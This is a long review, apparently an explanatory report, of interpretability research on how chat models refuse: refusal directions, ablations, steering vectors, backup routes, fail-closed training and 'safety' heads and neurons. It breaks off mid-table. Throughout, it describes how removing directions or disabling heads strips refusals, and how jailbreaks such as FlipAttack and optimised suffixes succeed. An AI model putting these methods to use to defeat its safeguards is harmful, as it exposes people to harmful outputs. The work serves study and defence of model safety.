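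All the tested models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had sets of up to five perpendicular directions that met these goals. Weighted sums of the directions in a set, with no negative weights, also controlled refusal, though less reliably as the set grew. These sums form a cone in the space of activations.

Removing one of two perpendicular directions can still reduce how much of the other later layers produce. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They therefore introduced a stricter condition called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other just as strongly present in the activations at every layer.

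Several directions approximately met this condition. Removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random vector, although each further direction had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the independent directions together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference of means. Removing several differences of means from different layers had no larger effect than removing one, so the independent directions seem to capture something that the difference of means leaves out.

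This evidence counts against the claim that only one direction is necessary, but not against the claim that the original direction is necessary. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two signals exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces signals of 4 and 3. Removing either signal stops the refusal, so both are necessary. If the threshold were 2, either signal would be enough on its own, so removing one would change nothing, and the test that Arditi and colleagues used would have missed both.

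The new directions may not be fully separate. Wollschläger and colleagues trained them all towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the original difference of means. They acknowledge that shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also enforced independence only at the last token of harmful prompts, so the directions might still interact elsewhere.

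### Removing refusal from a steering vector

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, March 2026) tested the single-direction account in another way. It examined vectors that developers might add to a model to change traits other than refusal, such as sycophancy or openness, and found that these vectors also affected safety. Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests without steering, and to 42% when steered with a vector for "self-awareness".

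Li and colleagues suspected that the vectors overlapped with the refusal direction. They compared each vector's overlap to its effect on harmful answers under an attack that makes the model begin its reply with a set sentence. In five of six models the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, meaning that vectors pointing away from refusal made harmful answers more common. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no clear relationship.

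The overlap accounts for only part of the effect, despite this strong correlation. Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each steering vector before adding the vector to the model, and most of the effect remained. They left the model's own refusal direction in place. In Qwen2.5 14B, under the same attack, steering had shifted the rate of harmful answers by an average of 20.6 percentage points. After the removal, it still shifted the rate by 17.4 points, a reduction of 16%. Across models and attacks, the typical reduction was between 15% and 25%.

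Li and colleagues consider two explanations for the remaining effect. The steering vectors may act on other directions that matter for safety, as the work on cones would predict. Alternatively, later layers may turn what is left of the vector back into a change along the refusal direction. In that case, all the harm could still occur through that single direction, even though the vector no longer contains it.

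An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding the trimmed vector while holding the refusal direction at its unsteered value in every later layer. If the rate of harmful answers returned to normal, later layers must have rebuilt the removed component; if not, other directions are involved. Without that experiment, the study weakens the single-direction account but doesn't refute it.

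### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The difference of means compares harmful instructions with harmless ones. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the difference also compares refused instructions with answered ones. The calculation therefore can't show whether the direction represents harm, refusal or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this. They use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

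To separate harmfulness from refusal, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds. They compared the model's states at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template that follows it.

At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they lay closer to other accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model had refused moved from the harmless group to the refused group between the same two positions. These measurements suggest that harm is easiest to read at the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse a few tokens later, but they don't show that either signal affects what the model does.

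For their intervention experiments, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2 it was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore described a request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".

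The unaltered model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mostly triggers a refusal without changing that judgement.

The claim about the harmfulness direction is well supported, because a vector that simply pushed the model towards refusing would not produce the word "Certainly". The claim about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer for a cake and a natural way to refuse. In another example, from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, adding the refusal direction changed the answer for a request to make a bomb from "Certainly", which was correct, to "No". The direction may simply favour the word "No",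 in which case the cake example is not evidence about the model's judgement.

A reader raised a similar concern in a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong. The researchers suggested in reply that the direction may produce words that express refusal, which can be shallower than a decision to decline. Asking the model to answer with neutral labels, such as A and B, would avoid confusing the two.

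Other evidence suggests that models can represent harm without the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal signal of harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites work by Llorente-Saguer that recovered a harm direction in models whose refusal direction had been removed, although the harm direction varied with how the researcher combined activations from different tokens.

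Arditi and colleagues also examined four models that had not yet had safety training and so did not refuse. In these models, the direction taken from the corresponding chat model already distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones, so it carries some information about harm even without refusal. They suggest that safety training may have connected this existing signal to refusals.

The claim that models recognise harm *by means of* this direction still lacks good support. A direct test would be to remove the refusal direction, ask the model which requests are harmful, and compare its accuracy with that of the intact model. If refusals disappeared but accuracy did not fall, recognition would not depend on the direction. The distinction between recognising harm and refusing already has a practical use, as *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the two directions together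 to make models safer.

### Edits that open an unused route

Both of Arditi and colleagues' tests rest on the assumption that an edited model works in roughly the same way as an unedited one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already challenged that assumption in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Neel Nanda also co-wrote the refusal paper.) They showed that editing a direction or a larger subspace can change a model's output as if the edit had changed a particular feature, when it has actually activated a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model does not normally use.

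Suppose the residual stream contains two numbers, a and b. The number a is 10 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The number b is 0 on every ordinary request, but the model would refuse if b rose above 3. Something else causes the model's actual refusals. An experimenter who doesn't know this tests the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71).

The harmful state (10, 0) contains 7.1 units of this diagonal direction. Copying those units into the harmless state (0, 0) produces (5, 5), and the model refuses because b is now 5. The edit has combined a number that the model doesn't use with one that doesn't normally vary, but the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction carries the signal behind ordinary refusals.

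Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They said it can cover even intuitive and desirable explanations, including some that Makelov and colleagues would not call illusions. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

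If that is right, meeting the definition isn't enough to discredit an explanation. But the reply does not show that any particular edit acts through the model's normal route, so an experimenter still has to provide evidence of that. Makelov and colleagues do not reject such edits altogether and discuss what additional evidence would support them.

The difference of means partly avoids this problem. In the example, b is 0 for both harmful and harmless requests, so the difference of means is (10, 0). It has no b component, so adding it would not make the model refuse. This protection is strongest at the layer and token where the researchers calculated the means. Elsewhere, the same vector may have other effects.

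The objection is therefore a bigger problem for the addition test than for the removal test. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at every token of a harmless request, including tokens where even a harmful request might not produce such a signal, so the resulting refusals could arise through an unusual mechanism. Joad and colleagues' results also suggest that addition is unspecific. The directions for their 11 categories differed considerably, yet adding any of them raised refusals on harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. A successful addition therefore does not identify the direction that the model normally uses. Joshi and colleagues call this kind of steering vector a "control handle", which need not correspond to a variable in the model's computation.

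Removing a direction mostly takes out what is already there, but it can also introduce a new value. Removing the diagonal direction from the harmful state (10, 0) leaves (5, −5), which changes b from 0 to −5. This might cancel a refusal that came from elsewhere, and the experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction is necessary.

Arditi and colleagues provide some evidence from Qwen 1.8B that the direction also changes along with refusals when nobody edits the model. The direction was strongly present on harmful requests and stayed strong when they appended random text, but it fell to about the level of harmless requests when they appended a particular nonsense string that makes the model comply. A mechanism that was dormant in normal use would not behave this way. The result is an association from one string and one small model, but together with the removal test it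 makes a strong case that this model's refusals normally use the direction.

The objection applies more strongly to the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, because they selected each one by the effect of editing it. They found suffixes that weakened one of these directions through text alone and produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But they had optimised the suffixes both to weaken the direction and to make the model comply, so the compliance might have had other causes. The result shows that some inputs can weaken the direction, but not that ordinary refusals depend on it.

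### What refusal benchmarks had already shown

Behavioural tests had already shown that these models refused most harmful requests but could be made to answer many of them. When given the 159 requests mentioned above directly, the intact Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to at most 0.5%, and the Qwen models to between 7.0% and 9.5%. Attacks that optimised a nonsense suffix for each request raised the figure to between 28% and 36% for Llama-2, and to about 80% for the two Qwen models tested. Earlier researchers had also shown that a small amount of retraining could undo a model's refusals.

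The 100 requests in the main test covered ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. The 95% refusal rate could have come from one mechanism serving all ten categories or from ten separate mechanisms that each worked well. Removing one direction reduced the rate to 1%, so refusals in all ten categories must have shared a dependency. A developer could therefore expect damage to that direction to weaken refusals in every category.

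The intervention also let Li and colleagues predict, in five of six models, whether steering for an unrelated trait would make harmful answers more common. They measured how much the steering vector overlapped with the refusal direction, whereas using a refusal benchmark would have required testing each vector.

Refusal rates also don't show why a model has stopped refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests written in code, points out that the model may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it without acting on it. The first fault would require more or better safety data, and the second would require repairing the link between recognition and refusal. The study tried to distinguish them with a probe but did not succeed, and it cites Arditi and colleagues' practice of selecting a direction by intervention as the standard the probe had yet to meet.

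However, the benchmarks remain better evidence of how often users will obtain harmful answers. The 1% refusal rate describes an altered model, and users of a hosted chatbot cannot make that alteration. To learn how the intact model will respond to users, a developer still has to test it on the kinds of requests they send.

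## When removing one part changes nothing: backup routes to refusal

Suppose a model has two internal routes, A and B, and either one can make it refuse. An experimenter runs the same 100 harmful prompts with each combination of routes switched on or off:

| Route A | Route B | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 98 |
| off | on | 97 |
| on | off | 96 |
| off | off | 10 |

Removing route A alone eliminates one of the original 98 refusals, and removing route B alone eliminates two. Dividing each loss by 98 gives necessity scores of 1% and 2%, so each route appears unnecessary when tested alone. Removing both eliminates 88 refusals, a score of 90%, which shows that most refusals depend on at least one of the two routes being intact.

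If A and B had handled different prompts, removing both would have eliminated three refusals, the sum of the separate losses. The much larger loss shows that the routes back each other up. Assuming that switching off a route never turns compliance into a refusal, the counts imply that either route alone was enough to produce a refusal on 85 or 86 of the 100 prompts.

Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two stones hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. On the simplest version of David Lewis's counterfactual account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Neither stone meets this condition, because the other would have broken the window anyway. In a related case, preemption, the second person throws only if the first misses. In a model, route B might likewise be active alongside route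 A or stay inactive until A is gone.

Joint ablation covers both cases by testing whether the model still refuses with both routes removed. The table also shows that A is necessary whenever B is missing, since removing A with B already off lowers refusals from 96 to 10. Removing two parts does more general damage than removing one, so the fair control is to remove a random pair of the same size.

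### Self-repair in language models

The first evidence that language models compensate for lost parts came from ordinary text prediction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. For each layer, the researchers measured how much its own output added to the logit of the model's preferred next word, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer.

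An ablation removes a layer's own contribution and can also disrupt later layers, so the logit was expected to fall by at least the size of that contribution. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more than before. Some later MLP blocks, which normally push the logit down, pushed it down less. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a model and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

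Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, using the kind of text the models had trained on. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has compensated for 60% of the head's contribution. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families. The amount varied greatly between heads and from one word to the next, and sometimes the model overcorrected and predicted the word better without the head.

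Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup route. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rest grows by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

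The replacement value matters here too. Researchers tested one head in a small model on the words where it contributed most. The rescaling worked in this direction 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and every time when they set the output to zero. A surprisingly small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence for a second route, and an experimenter also has to show that some other component changed its behaviour.

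### Silent features that switch on

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) looked for backup routes to refusal itself in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a state of the residual stream as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number measures the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction in the stream. Scaling each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results approximately rebuilds the original state. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons. To ablate a feature, an experimenter sets its strength to zero and rebuilds the state, adding back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

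Prakash and colleagues began their search with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds. In each layer, they took the features whose directions were closest to it and ablated more and more of them until the model complied. They then tested random blocks of five features and discarded every block that made little difference to the probability that the reply would begin with the word "I", as many refusals do. Finally, they used a statistical model of pairs of features to find others that interact with the ones they had kept.

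Before that last stage, ablating the selected features made Llama comply with 70% of 861 harmful prompts and Gemma with 33%. The search had selected 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so general damage does not explain the result.

However, 77 of Llama's 110 features and 1,656 of Gemma's had been inactive on the prompts for which the search selected them. Setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing. Yet when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, the number of successful prompts fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Ablating the active features must have switched on some of the inactive ones. This is preemption, and the usual ways of finding candidates miss such features because ablating one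 on its own has no effect and a readout of the unedited model shows no activity.

It is less clear that the silent features form a second route for *detecting* harm. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at special tokens in the chat format, and nearly all of those did so at the marker that opens every text. At each token, a transformer can use only that token and earlier ones, so a feature's activity at the opening marker cannot depend on the user's request. It could still make the model more likely to refuse in general. When Prakash and colleagues forced such features on in Gemma, the model called meditation illegal and declined to discuss it. In Llama, the same intervention mostly produced repetitive text containing the word "no".

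Features can also interact because they are successive steps on a single route, rather than backups for each other. In Llama, ablating only the features from the last stage made the model comply with 330 of 372 prompts and reduced the activity of most of the features found earlier. The last-stage features probably feed into those found earlier, so removing either group stops the refusal.

### Training a model to refuse in several ways

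Engineers say that a system fails open if a fault leaves it unprotected, and fails closed if a fault leaves the protection in place. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary chat models fail open. Although these models may contain several directions related to refusal, removing one was enough to raise Llama3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 92%. Their remedy, published in February 2026, is to train a model to refuse while its existing refusal directions are missing:

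1. Use Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient-descent search to find a refusal direction in the current model.
2. Add this direction to a list, and remove every direction on the list from the residual stream, at all layers and tokens.
3. With the directions removed, train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts. With nothing removed, train it to answer 4,700 harmless prompts much as the original model did.
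4. Repeat from step 1, for ten rounds in all.

The removal in step 2 extends the formula for a single direction:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is a state of the stream, and the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the directions on the list. If the stream had three numbers and the list contained (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (7, 6, 2) would become (0, 0, 2). The model would then have to use the third number to learn to refuse.

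Coalson and Hong tested fail-closed training on five models against six kinds of jailbreak. It cut the average rate of harmful answers from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing defence reached 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but models with that defence complied with only 77.6% of harmless requests, compared with 88.5% after fail-closed training. Fail-closed training did not protect every model against an attacker who writes the first words of the reply. Under that attack, Llama3-8B still gave harmful answers to more than 80% of the prompts.

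The internal tests on Llama3-8B show what happens to a necessity test when redundancy succeeds. These are the rates of harmful answers to plain harmful prompts, in percent:

| Intervention | Original model | After fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the difference of means | 92 | 0 |
| Remove one newly optimised direction | 93 | 17 |
| Remove all ten directions on the list | not applicable | 1 |

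Training rewards the model for refusing without the directions on the list. If the training works, removing any one direction changes almost nothing, so its necessity score is close to zero. But three of the ten directions each cut the model's compliance with harmless requests below 10% when added on their own. Each of the three is therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary for it. An auditor who only removed directions one at a time would dismiss these three as idle, because the model has been trained to refuse without them.

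Removing both routes exposed the dependence in the worked example, but removing all ten directions from this model did not. The last round of training rewards refusal with all ten removed, so a model that completes it successfully must have some way of refusing that does not rely on them. The last five directions were also barely active on any prompts, and Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced mechanisms that no single direction captures.

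Testing only the known parts can miss a weakness, as the 17% in the table shows. Removing one direction, found by a fresh search of the finished model, did more harm than removing all ten on the list. Llama3-8B was the worst case among the four models that Coalson and Hong tested this way, and the figure for the others was at most 1.5%. A claim that a model has backups should therefore rest on a new search for weak points after training.

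For comparison, they trained another version of Llama3-8B, removing only the latest direction in each round. That version also learned several directions that could cause refusal when added. But its rate of harmful answers rose steadily from 0% to 97% as the experimenters removed more of these directions together. Its refusals therefore depended on those directions jointly, unlike the fail-closed model's, and the addition test could not reveal this difference.

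In another experiment, a real attack worked by disabling a single route to refusal, which shows why a backup matters. The attack, a jailbreak called FlipAttack, reverses the order of the words in a request. It succeeded 82% of the time against a version of Gemma2-9B trained with a different defence, and it reduced activity along that model's refusal direction by 96%. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its reply cut the success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%.

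### Varied openings and less concentrated refusal

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, August 2026) traces refusal's heavy dependence on one direction after ordinary training to the opening words of the training examples. Models often learn from refusals that begin alike, for example with "I'm sorry". At the first word of the reply, each example pushes the model's final state towards the direction that represents the target word. If every target is "I", the pushes are largely the same and produce similar changes in earlier layers.

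Labunets measures concentration by stable rank, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the part that lies along their strongest common direction. For the target words themselves, it comes to a simple expression:

stable rank = 1 / (share of examples with the most common opening)

The stable rank is 1 if all the refusals open with the same word, and 8 if they are split equally among eight opening words. The model's activations might not follow the targets this closely, so Labunets tested whether they did in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

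The main experiment used 40 harmless chemistry questions, which the model would normally answer. Labunets trained separate copies to refuse them, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and stopped training each one once it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank internally, and removing the difference of means reduced their refusals less. The largest drop in the refusal rate at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, and both drops shrank as training continued.

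A refusal mechanism can be spread across several directions without having backups. Suppose half the refusals depend entirely on direction A and the other half entirely on direction B. Removing either direction eliminates only half the refusals, but no prompt has a backup. Removing both directions together distinguishes this case from redundancy, because the joint loss equals the sum of the individual losses when the directions are separate and exceeds it when they back each other up, as in the table of routes A and B. Labunets left the removal of several directions for later work, so the experiment supports varied openings as a way to weaken one particular attack in one small model, but doesn't show whether they create backups.

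### Whether internal structure predicts a model's weaknesses

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. The first trained the models to imitate good replies, the second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Their data do not support their conclusion that the circuits they found "predict vulnerability profiles that standard behavioral evaluation cannot detect", which would be a strong argument for mechanistic testing if it held.

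To map the circuits, they copied activations from a harmless prompt into the run of a harmful one, one component at a time. They measured how far this moved the model from refusing towards complying, with 0 meaning no effect and 1 a complete switch. In Llama trained by imitation, a single attention head had the largest effect. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects under all three training methods. Reasoning-based training gave each model a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods, so the way a model learns to refuse seems to affect how it refuses internally. The comparison with ORPO is harder to interpret because ORPO used different training prompts.

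StrongREJECT, a standard behavioural benchmark, did detect these weaknesses. Llama trained by imitation often complied when a request was framed as role-play, and Qwen was prone to comply when a request was disguised, for instance by deleting its vowels. Nguyen and colleagues call the results preliminary. Each type of attack had only 60 prompts, so Qwen's 18.3% failure rate on requests without vowels, after ORPO training, is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 30%.

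The structure of the circuits also doesn't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe Gemma's circuit as uniform and redundant after both imitation and ORPO training, yet on StrongREJECT the imitation-trained model gave harmful answers to 31.0% of prompts and the ORPO model gave none. They also attribute the imitation-trained model's vulnerability to framing attacks to a *concentration* of effects in its attention heads, which contradicts their description of its circuit. Because they could cite either structure after seeing the results, their explanation did not predict those results.

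The word "redundant" is also doubtful. Changing any one of the measured components in these two Gemma models moved the outcome between 24% and 47% of the way towards compliance. If these components had working backups, changing just one would have had little effect, as in the worked example. The measurements show that many components matter to a similar degree. Testing whether any of them can stand in for another would require joint ablation, which the study did not use.

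To test the claim properly, researchers would need to predict from the circuits alone which attacks would succeed against each model, and record those predictions before running the attacks. The predictions would also need to be more accurate than ones based on ordinary refusal rates.

### Too many combinations to test

Joint ablation is the right test for backups, but nobody can apply it to every combination of parts, because n parts give 2ⁿ − 1 sets to remove. Two routes give 3 sets, and ten directions give 1,023. Coalson and Hong, who had ten directions, instead removed the first, then the first two, and so on up to all ten.

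Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,024. These form 523,776 pairs, so testing every pair on 200 prompts would take about 105 million runs. There are more than 178 million sets of three, and the number of all possible sets has 309 digits. Neurons or autoencoder features would give far more combinations to test than heads do.

One shortcut is to remove a large group of parts at once. If the model still refuses, then no smaller set within the group is necessary for refusal, assuming that removing more parts never restores a lost refusal. The experimenter can then skip testing those smaller sets. If refusals fail, the experimenter can split the group and search further. But large ablations also damage the model's other abilities. When Prakash and colleagues added more than 2,000 features to the ablation in Llama, its replies degenerated.

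Researchers therefore must choose which combinations to try, usually starting with parts that are active during refusals or that lie close to a known direction. This search can miss backups that stay inactive until another part is removed. If removing a pair of parts together stops refusals, and removing random pairs of the same size does not, this shows that the model depends on that pair for the prompts tested. A search that finds no such pair rules out only the pairs tried. Even testing every pair would miss three routes that can each produce the refusal alone.

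## Attention heads and neurons said to carry safety

Two studies from 2024 claimed to find small sets of components that keep a chat model safe. One identified "safety heads" among the attention heads and tested whether they were necessary by disabling them in a safe model. The other identified "safety neurons" in the MLP blocks and tested whether they were sufficient by copying their activations from a safe model into a less safe one. The models used, such as Llama-2 7B, are now several generations old, but researchers still use both terms.

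### Disabling single attention heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled one head at a time and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability with the head disabled. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. Safe models refuse in much the same words each time, so Zhou and colleagues took a large divergence as a sign that the model was moving towards compliance. But a head could also score highly by changing only the wording of a refusal, so they generated full replies with the top-scoring head disabled.

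Zhou and colleagues disabled the top-scoring attention head, which they chose separately for each request. In Llama-2 7B, this raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 4% to 64%, averaged over three sets of requests. In Vicuna 7B, another model built on Llama-2, the share rose from 27% to 55%. If disabling the head never made a model refuse a request it had otherwise answered, the probability of necessity is 60/96, or 63%, for Llama-2 and 28/73, or 38%, for Vicuna. These figures don't describe any particular head, because the head varied between requests. When Zhou and colleagues disabled the same head for every request, the share for Llama-2 still rose by about 60 percentage points.

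As a control, they disabled each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads in turn and found that only a few mattered. Scores on five unrelated tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, fell only slightly. The weakest part of the experiment is its measure of harmful answers. It counted any reply that contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals and was neither very short nor repetitive, without checking whether the reply would help someone do harm.

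A follow-up, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), uses the refusal direction to find such heads. It proposes training that spreads safety over more heads, for much the same reason that Coalson and Hong train models to refuse in several ways.

### Why the replacement value matters

For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and combines information from them in those proportions. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways. With *flat attention*, they made all the weights equal, so the head still produced an output but could no longer give more weight to the tokens that matter. With *near-zero output*, they left the weights unchanged and shrank the head's output to almost nothing.

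The two methods gave very different results in Llama-2. These are the increases in the share of harmful requests answered, in percentage points, averaged over experiments that disabled between one and five heads:

| Method | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flat attention | 68 | 63 |
| Near-zero output | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads protect the model by extracting information about harm. They suggest that reducing a head's output to near zero has little effect because models contain redundant parts. However, this stops the head from passing on what it normally extracts, just as flattening its attention does. If refusals needed that information, both methods should have stopped them, unless a backup took over when the output was near zero. It is unclear why that backup would not also work under flat attention.

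Another explanation is that a head with flat attention sends later layers a misleading signal that interferes with refusals. In that case, the experiment shows that a faulty head can stop refusals, but not that the model needs the head's normal output. The two methods also ranked different heads highest, and their top tens overlapped little, so the table may partly reflect which heads each method disabled. Applying both methods to the same head would remove that uncertainty.

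A third kind of replacement, *resampling*, would help to decide between the explanations. The experimenter replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. Suppose a neuron outputs 20 on harmful requests, and either 0 or 10 on harmless ones, depending on whether they are phrased as questions. Its average on harmless requests might be 5, a value that never occurs and that later layers may handle badly. Resampling from harmless requests always gives 0 or 10, which are the values later layers normally receive when a request is harmless.

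Resampling also has a drawback, because the substituted value carries other information about its source prompt, such as whether that prompt was a question. The experimenter therefore has to average over many draws.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of ten models, replaces neurons' activations with averages instead of zeros. It checks that the altered states stay close to normal, and on average they kept more than 99.5% of their original length. It also compares each candidate with 300 control neurons and repeats the search to find backups that become active through self-repair. The evidence that Zhou and colleagues' heads are necessary would be much stronger if the heads passed such a test with resampled outputs.

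### Copying neurons from a safer model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activations changed when a model learned to be safe. They trained Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to hold conversations, then further trained a copy of each with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply, in this case the less harmful one, more likely relative to the other.

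Chen and colleagues ran both versions on the same text and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed:

change score = √(average of (activation before DPO − activation after DPO)²)

The researchers then let the version without safety training write replies. Before each new token, they ran the safe version on the same text and copied the activations of its 20,000 highest-scoring neurons into the other version. These neurons make up 3% to 6% of the total, depending on the model.

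Chen and colleagues did not report how often the models gave harmful responses. They used a separate model to give each reply a "cost", where lower means safer. These are the average costs on their main set of requests:

| Model | Before DPO | With neurons copied | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 |

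Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect, so the choice of neurons matters.

In Gemma, the copied neurons restore 81% of the safety that DPO produces, less than the over 90% that Chen and colleagues report. DPO lowers Gemma's cost score from −8.2 to −13.6, a gain of 5.4 points, and the copied neurons lower it to −12.6, a gain of 4.4. The final score of −12.6 is 93% of −13.6, but that comparison ignores the starting score. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the neurons account for 71% to 82% of the improvement across the three models.

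This is good evidence of sufficiency, but Chen and colleagues used a form of training that could only rescale activations in the MLP blocks. The whole difference between the two versions therefore had to pass through MLP neurons, and copying all of them would have restored it completely. The new finding is that about one neuron in twenty is enough to restore most of it. Ordinary safety training also changes attention heads, so the result may not hold for models trained that way.

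The study's closest test of necessity was an experiment on about 15,000 neurons that mattered for both safety and helpfulness. It replaced these neurons' activations in the safe model with those from a version trained to be helpful. The safe model's harmfulness score rose by 9.7 points for Llama-2, 7.4 for Mistral and 2.8 for Gemma, so safety depends on what these neurons do. But the new activations may push the model towards answering rather than just remove a source of caution. The neurons also aren't specific to safety, since the same change made the model more helpful.

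The revised version of the study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, still estimates that about 5% of neurons are safety neurons, whereas Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, estimate below 1%. Both estimates can be right, because Chen and colleagues counted the neurons needed to reproduce most of a safety score, while Zhao, Zhang and colleagues counted those that are consistently crucial for handling harmful requests. *Who Transfers Safety?* describes a small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages, based on both activating and suppressing neurons.

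### How much toxic neurons explain

A component can contribute to a model's safety without being the main cause of it. This distinction was at issue in a dispute over how DPO makes models write less toxic text (insults, slurs or sexual content). In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) attributed the improvement in GPT-2 to lower activity in a few "toxic" neurons, whose outputs make toxic words more likely. On their account, the neurons can still promote such words after DPO, but the model bypasses them.

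Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the improvement this explains. Andrew Lee, the lead researcher on the original study, is one of the co-authors. They trained a probe to recognise toxic text and picked the 256 neurons whose outputs pointed most closely in the probe's direction. In the model without DPO, they set these neurons to their average activations after DPO and left everything else alone. They then compared the fall in toxicity with the fall that DPO itself produces:

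share explained = (toxicity before DPO − toxicity with neurons changed) / (toxicity before DPO − toxicity after DPO)

A classifier scored the toxicity of replies to 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The revised version of the paper gives these results:

| Model | Before DPO | 256 neurons changed | After DPO | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
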